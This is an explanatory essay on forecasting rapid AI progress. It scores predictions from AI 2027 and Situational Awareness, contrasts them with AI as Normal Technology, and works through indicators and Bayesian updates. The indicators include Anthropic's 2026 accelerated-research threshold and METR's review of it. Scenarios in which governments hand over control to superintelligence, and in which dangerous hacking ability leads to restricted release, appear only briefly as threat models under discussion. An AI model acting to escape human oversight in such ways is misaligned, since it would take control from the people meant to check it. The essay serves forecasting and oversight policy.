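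In August the team put the pace at 70% to 90%. In November Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by as much as it does five months later in the story.

These results are consistent. The February score covers about nine months and the August score about sixteen. If the pace averaged 65% over the first nine months and 80% over all sixteen, it was about 100% over the last seven. Part of that rise came from the team dropping some old predictions in August, including the one for the mid-2025 coding score, where the actual result had fallen far short.

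The November result covers one measure at one company. It also describes the current rate of progress, while the earlier scores describe total progress to date, and progress can be behind the forecast while moving faster than the forecast requires. Before November, the research speed-up had been one of the measures furthest behind the forecast, partly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Evidence from inside Anthropic then replaced estimates outsiders had made from surveys and small studies.

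The five-month lead may be overstated. The scenario assumes that algorithms normally supply half of AI progress, so algorithmic progress must be 2.4 times as fast to make total progress 1.7 times as fast. The scenario reaches that level around January 2027, which would make the lead about two months.

Another measure, the length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, may be well behind the story. At the story's pace, it would reach three weeks by the end of 2026. The public figure in September was about three hours. Closing that gap would take more than five doublings, or 19 months at the recent rate. But METR's original tasks had become too easy to measure the best models well, so the true gap could be smaller.

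The story's clearest error is about China. In the story, the Chinese government starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, pools the companies' work and builds a giant data centre beside a nuclear power station. The team saw no sign of this by August, although it still thought the story was about right on China's six-month lag and 12% share of computing power. The error matters for the military claim because fear of a centralised Chinese project drives many of the American government's choices in the story. The team also judged that American companies had weaker security than in the story, and a survey measure of public concern about AI had barely moved.

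The dates have much more room for error than these scores might suggest. In the story, superintelligence arrives 32 months after publication. It would arrive at the end of 2041 if progress averaged 16% of the story's pace, which is far below any of the overall scores. But a good score for 2025 and 2026 mostly confirms trends in computing, revenue and coding, and can't show that robots would multiply or that governments would hand over control.

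### Two other reviews

A public scorecard from mid-2026 graded eight predictions from *Situational Awareness*, two years after Aschenbrenner published it:

| Prediction | Grade |
|---|---|
| Models outperform college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Computing and algorithms each improve about threefold a year | On track |
| Investment heads towards a trillion dollars | On track, ahead of his forecast |
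| Open models fade and secret algorithms protect the American lead | Wrong |
| AI does an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Open |
| The American government starts its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives one side a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

Two of the three successes concern money and computing, which are easier to extrapolate than their effects. The wrong prediction is only one of eight, but it matters more than the count implies because it bears on Aschenbrenner's military argument, which relies on the United States keeping its best AI from rivals. Open models, which anyone can download and run, were three to six months behind the best private ones. If rivals can download something nearly as good half a year later, secrecy does little more than delay them. The grade is a little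 harsh, because the very best models are still private, and a six-month lead could be enough if AI were improving very fast.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026) looked for parallels between the scenario and the news, and found several in Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In the scenario, training a model to write code also makes it a good hacker, and its developer later keeps a dangerous model from the public. Anthropic reported that Mythos's hacking ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, and gave only about 40 organisations access to the model. The reviewer moved a forecast for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031, and took China's near-absence from the news as evidence that China would play a smaller part than it does in the scenario.

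The causal link between coding and hacking is a real success, because the team stated it in advance. Other parallels are looser. FutureSearch compares the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic with a passage in which OpenBrain sidelines employees who worry about safety, but these are different events with different causes. Anyone who searches a long story for matches will find some. FutureSearch is also not a wholly independent judge, because it helped produce the scenario's original timeline forecast, though its own dates were later.

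### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the most developed description of gradual change. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in the same month that *AI 2027* appeared. It predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades. "Normal" here means comparable to electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

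They separate three processes that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, and adoption is the decision to use the products. In a slide presentation, Narayanan gives the example of a language model leading to an AI code editor, which lets individuals make simple apps. A test of the language model can't show whether the editor is useful or how many people will change the way they work.

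Suppose a technology needs two years for invention, three for innovation and twenty for adoption. Making invention ten times faster would cut the total only from 25 years to 23.2. If AI also halved the time for the other two stages, the total would fall to 11.7 years. *AI as Normal Technology* and Aschenbrenner therefore disagree mostly about whether very capable AI would remove the obstacles to its own adoption. Precedent supports *AI as Normal Technology*, though earlier technologies could not help with their own adoption.

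In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk from July, Narayanan (2026) stated more clearly than before what could prove the framework wrong. He said it holds unless some discontinuity occurs, such as AI improving itself. This exception weakens the forecast, which no longer rules out an abrupt change caused by research feedback. But he also argued that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. That prediction has no such exception, so mass unemployment soon after a laboratory breakthrough would refute it.

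Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), on 10 November, the same day the AI Futures Project moved its dates forward. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think organisations and institutions will set the pace of social change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they want to find out whether trials can safely go faster.

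They also tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. This fits METR's finding that models are much weaker when a computer can't check the answer. The result is evidence against fully automated research in 2026, but much weaker evidence against it in 2030. A company may also be able to speed up its research greatly before AI can write a good paper alone.

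### Four possible worlds to 2041

Economic and military change can happen at different speeds. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, but that may be true of how people think about AI without being true of the changes themselves. The table assumes that in every world AGI arrives in 2031 and people keep control of it. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2036 can add five years to every date.

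| | Both abrupt | Both gradual | Only military change abrupt | Only economic change abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | *AI 2027*, with later dates | *AI as Normal Technology* | Inference | Inference |
| 2028 (inference) | AI does most research at a few companies, while other firms have changed little | AI writes most code, but people choose what to research | Governments keep the best hacking models for themselves | Power stations and data centres take a growing share of investment |
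| 2031 (inference) | Office hiring collapses and the first robot factories open | AI passes the tests for AGI, but most firms use it for parts of jobs | One state can disable a rival's networks for weeks | Rival countries build robot factories at about the same time |
| 2036 (inference) | Output grows 25% a year, and the leader can defeat most non-nuclear states quickly | Output grows 3% a year, and hospitals and courts are still reorganising | The leader has won a crisis through its AI advantage, but output still grows 3% a year | Output grows 25% a year, and the major powers have similar weapons |
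| 2041 (inference) | Machines make most goods, and one country or alliance sets the terms | Many office jobs consist of directing and checking AI | Military power has shifted, but most working lives have not | Countries are far richer, and nuclear deterrence still holds |
| World output in 2041, if 2026 = 100 (inference) | About 840 | About 156 | About 156 | About 840 |

The output figures assume 3% growth until 2031. In the two worlds with an economic boom, growth is then 10% for two years and 25% afterwards. All four worlds have the same output in 2031, so growth statistics up to then could not distinguish them.

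In the world where only military power changes abruptly, governments might keep the best models secret while safety rules, liability and slow construction hold back civilian use. People would read about a short crisis that one side won with surprising ease, but their jobs would be much the same as before. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos shows that a powerful model can reach a few organisations long before the public.

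A boom without a military shift is more likely if good AI spreads quickly, since rivals would then grow at similar rates. The small gap between open and private models suggests that it would spread quickly. The military balance could still change later if one country grew faster for long enough. If two economies started out equal and one grew 25% a year while the other grew 15%, the first would be 1.5 times as large as the second after five years and 2.3 times as large after ten.

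## Choosing indicators and updating on them

Indicators can show which of these four worlds is coming before growth figures do, because growth figures will not show it until it has begun. An indicator is a measurable quantity with a threshold set in advance, whose value is more likely under one forecast than under the others.

### What makes an indicator useful

To be useful, an indicator has to be measured regularly and published. The forecaster has to choose the threshold before the figures come out, because people who already expect a boom can find support for it in almost any number. The indicator also has to give a result early enough for people to prepare. A four-year doubling of world output would settle the economic claim, but too late for preparation.

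Most news about AI fails a further test, which is that the reading should be much likelier if the forecast is right than if it is wrong. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of the reading if the forecast is right ÷ chance of the reading if it is wrong

A new benchmark record has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep improving, as Aschenbrenner does, so a record would not surprise any of them. If a record next year has a 99% chance under an abrupt forecast and a 97% chance otherwise, seeing one should raise a forecaster's probability of an abrupt arrival from 25% to 25.4%.

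A rise in AI investment looks more informative, but a building boom would produce it as well. Suppose a forecaster considers three possible futures and then sees investment double:

| Future | Chance before | Chance that investment doubles | Chance after it doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt economic change | 25% | 80% | 32% |
| Building boom, then ordinary growth | 45% | 80% | 58% |
| AI spending fades | 30% | 20% | 10% |

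The probability of abrupt change rises by seven percentage points, but only because fading has become less likely. A building boom is still 1.8 times as likely as abrupt change. To distinguish between those two, the forecaster needs an indicator that would move differently in each, such as the price of computing equipment. That price should rise in a building boom and fall if machines are making machines more cheaply.

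### Eleven indicators

The thresholds and warning times in this table are judgements. Each warning time starts when the indicator crosses its threshold and ends at the event in the claim.

| Indicator | Published by | Threshold | Latest reading | Warning time | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress, compared with the pace before AI helped much | METR and AI companies, irregularly | 3 times, at two companies | About 1.9 at Anthropic, no significant speed-up at Google DeepMind in October | 1–3 years | Feasibility |
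| Share of a company's AI research that AI does with only high-level supervision | Anthropic | 90% | 26% in August | 1–2 years | Feasibility |
| Length of employees' own tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Outside analysts, from OpenAI and Google data | 40 hours | 16 minutes at OpenAI, 9 at Google | 1–3 years | Feasibility |
| AI companies' yearly sales to firms outside the AI industry | Company accounts | $1.5 trillion, or 5% of American output | Leading company's total sales ran at about $20 billion a year in late 2025 | 1–2 years | Economic |
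| Output per hour in American business | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Up 5% a year for two years | Up 2.4% | 1–5 years | Economic |
| Real interest rate that investors expect for 2036–2046 | US Treasury, through its bond yields | 5% | Ordinary ten-year yield up about a point in a year | 3–10 years | Economic |
| New industrial robots | International Federation of Robotics, an industry body | Doubles two years in a row | About half a million a year in 2021–2024 | 2–4 years | Economic |
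| Computing power of new AI chips | Epoch AI and chipmakers | Grows tenfold in a year while prices fall | Computer prices rising at a 13.1% annual rate | 1–3 years | Economic |
| Average time to deliver a major American weapon | GAO | Under 6 years | More than 12 years | 2–5 years | Military |
| China's lag behind the best American models | Independent testers | More than 2 years | Some months, for public models | 1–3 years | Military |
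| Secrecy rules covering a leading company's AI research | Laws, contracts, court records and the press | Imposed by the United States or China | No sign of nationalisation in China by August | Months to 2 years | Military |

The threshold for AI-led research is high because the work left to people limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI did 26% of the work and people did the rest no faster than before, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast.

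The military rows have a serious gap in their coverage of cyber operations. Faster weapons deliveries would give years of warning of a new missile or drone fleet, but a cyber advantage could take only weeks to build and would not appear in GAO's figures. Secrecy rules might give a little notice of it, but the other public measures are unlikely to give any.

With eleven indicators, one or two false alarms are normal. If each had an independent 10% chance of crossing its threshold in a world without abrupt change, at least one would cross 69% of the time. In an abrupt world where each had a 60% chance, six or seven should cross. A forecaster should therefore write down in advance how many crossings to expect under each forecast, and count the indicators that don't cross as well as those that do.

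### Working an update

Suppose a forecaster gives abrupt economic change a 25% chance. The number of new robots then doubles two years in a row. The forecaster had judged this 60% likely if the change was coming and 20% likely if it wasn't, so the likelihood ratio is 3.

Out of 100 possible futures, 25 contain the abrupt change, and robots double in 15 of those. The other 75 do not contain it, and robots double in 15 of those as well. Half the futures that match the evidence are therefore abrupt, so the forecaster should move to 50%. The same calculation is shorter in odds:

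new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 3, multiplied by 3, become 1 to 1.

If robot numbers had not doubled by the date the forecaster set, 10 abrupt futures and 60 others would remain, and the chance would fall to 14%. People often skip this downward update. Someone who raises an estimate when robots double but doesn't lower it when they fail to double will become more confident over time whatever happens.

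Now suppose the forecaster also sees robot makers' revenue double, and that this too, taken alone, is three times as likely before an abrupt change. Multiplying by 3 again would give odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. But a company that sells twice as many robots usually earns more in any future, so most of the second reading follows from the first. The correct ratio for the second reading compares its chances once the forecaster already knows the first:

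| Relation between the two readings | Ratio for the second, given the first | Chance after both |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated causes | 3 | 75% |
| Largely the same cause (90% against 75%) | 1.2 | 55% |
| The second always follows the first | 1 | 50% |

The error grows with every related indicator. Five readings with a likelihood ratio of 3, treated as independent, would take a forecaster from 25% to almost 99%. If they all came from one cause, the right answer would be 50%, the same as after a single reading.

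The simplest protection is to group indicators by cause and make one update for each group. Sales, chips and interest rates in the table of indicators could all rise because investors are excited about AI. The indicators for the pace of progress and the share of AI-led research both rely heavily on data from Anthropic. METR's study and the forecasts that people revised because of it also belong in one group.

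### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

The events around Anthropic's threshold in 2026 show how such an indicator works in practice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is that the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which means that the company observes or expects progress at double the old pace, plausibly because of automation, and that progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues. The old pace is either the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the best rate it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster.

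The policy defines doubling the rate of growth as fitting two years' normal growth into one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, double the rate is 81-fold. Merely doubling the ninefold figure would give 18-fold, which is only 1.3 times the normal rate.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, followed the company's statements as it prepared to sell shares to the public:

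| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 July | Cut-off date for the models in the August risk report |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the report, which puts the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | The share prospectus warns that Anthropic may notice an acceleration only after it has happened |
| 2 November | An amended prospectus adds that this has already happened in the past, and that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
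| 5 November | METR publishes its review of the August report |
| 9 November | Anthropic writes that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | A second amendment announces that Anthropic has met the threshold |

The last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall pace and its expectations of future models.

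METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but its main criticism of the August report was that the public version understated how much progress had sped up. The public version's "less than 2" is true of the 1.97 that METR derived from the private version, but it would also be true of 1.2. Brinsa recounts that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic had a partial defence, since it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations also leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had crossed it by then.

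The threshold is clearly defined but hard to measure. METR's team would not have been surprised if the true pace was 1.3 times the old one, or three times. A threshold of 2 lies in the middle of that range, so no available reading could show clearly whether Anthropic was above or below it. With an error that large, a forecaster would need a reading of about 3 to be confident that the true figure was above 2. The table of indicators therefore uses 3, although the higher threshold gives less warning.

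The announcement gave little warning in any case, because it came almost four months after the report's cut-off date. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old pace throughout, it made nearly eight months of ordinary progress before the announcement. The word "expect" in the policy is meant to shorten this delay, since a benchmark trend only reflects research already done. But outsiders can't check what Anthropic expects. The prospectus doesn't identify the future models or give the size or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects from them, and the company redacted its forecasts, among other material, from METR's study.

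The company also had reasons to judge a borderline result either way. Meeting the threshold brings extra work, including logging all critical AI development and doing more ambitious security research, which is a reason to decide that the result falls short. But rapid progress might attract investors, and failing to disclose a known risk could expose the company to lawsuits.

Suppose a forecaster at 25% judged METR's study twice as likely if an abrupt change was coming as if one was not. The study would then raise the estimate to 40%. Anthropic's announcement five days later came from the same company and probably drew on much of the same data. Once METR's findings were public, the announcement might have been 95% likely if an abrupt change was coming and 85% likely otherwise, which would raise the estimate to 43%. Doubling the odds again, as if the announcement were independent evidence,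 would have given 57%.

### How readings can mislead

Public models give an incomplete and sometimes distorted picture of AI progress. The August risk report described an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A constant delay between building and releasing models would hide the current level of ability but not the speed of progress, while a changing delay would distort both. Suppose a company held models back for one month at the start of a year and seven months at the end. Its public models would show only six months of progress that year, half the true pace. If the company then released everything at once, outsiders would see a jump that never happened inside the company. To avoid this problem, METR dated Anthropic's unreleased models by the day they became available to most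 Anthropic employees. Other companies could publish the same dates without releasing the models.

The most important evidence is the hardest to publish without redactions. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is plausible, because a good explanation of why research has sped up would help others speed up theirs. But METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". A forecaster should therefore give METR's conclusion less weight than an openly published measurement, without dismissing it.

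Tests also become less useful as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have saturated, meaning that models score too near the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. As a result, the company had become less confident in its conclusion that the risk from automated research was still low. Staff surveys can fill the gap, but they are prone to other errors. METR reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". In a survey of 20 people, one answer is worth five percentage points. METR recommended larger samples, more detailed answer options and more leading indicators.

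Replacing a saturated test can change the measured trend even for the same models, as happened when METR enlarged its set of tasks. An organisation that changes its test should run both the old and new versions for a while, so that forecasters can tell a change in AI from a change in the test.

Military indicators have the opposite problem, because governments deliberately hide the most important readings. A halt in publication can sometimes be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, inferred that their governments were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. The same inference is weaker for AI because companies have commercial reasons to stop publishing, and are likely to do so whether or not a government is involved. A better sign would be researchers moving from companies to government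 laboratories, or a company suddenly withdrawing a model it had been about to sell.

### Proposals for better visibility

In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI laboratories publish three measures: how much of their AI research AI does itself, how well people can oversee and interrupt AI agents, and how the laboratory divides its computing power. The first measure bears most directly on research feedback. The third would help show whether AI caused a speed-up, because a company could also speed up its research by moving chips to it from customers.

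Anthropic published its own figures for all three and plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to its internal risk teams' access. Evaluators who stayed could measure the same quantities every few months, which would be better than a single study. But the arrangement is voluntary, and one company's figures can't show whether the whole industry is speeding up.

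Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making such reports compulsory and uniform. They point out that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify what to measure. The measures they list include the fraction of research contributions that AI produces, improvements in algorithmic efficiency, and how companies split research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The spending figures would help determine whether the returns parameter *r* is above 1.

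They also suggest that outside auditors could work inside some AI companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors do at American nuclear power stations. Companies whose AI systems are most capable of AI research would have the strictest duties. In a comment on the American government's AI action plan, METR asked officials to measure how far leading developers have automated their research. Officials could see confidential figures without revealing them to competitors, but the benefit to forecasters outside government would depend on how much officials published.

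Congress could act faster by demanding documents from one company. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. The subpoena could settle what Anthropic knew in November 2026, but it would provide only one reading, and identifying a trend requires several.

Anthropic's policy already requires outside review of some risk reports. If a report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and redactions stop readers from judging the report's conclusions, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish comments. The rule refers to individual models, but the announcement of 10 November concerned the company's overall pace, so it is unclear whether the next report will need a full review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, can demand one anyway. It had not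 done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different yardstick in November. Companies would each adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their AI well enough. People often express the loss as perplexity:

perplexity = *e*^loss

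A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain about the next piece of text as someone guessing between two equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to using it as a limit because it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. For example, a company close to the limit could stop pretraining just short of it and add the missing ability through reinforcement learning, which the loss does not measure.

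These objections are much stronger against using loss as a limit than against using it as an indicator. As long as no rule depends on the loss, companies have little reason to distort it, and a sudden change in its trend is informative. Comparing companies would still be hard, because loss depends on the text being predicted and on how the model divides it into pieces. An outside evaluator could solve both problems by testing every model on the same secret text and measuring the loss per character. Publishing that figure next to a score for the finished model would also reveal the shift that worries Kaplan, since the score would keep rising while the loss stayed flat.
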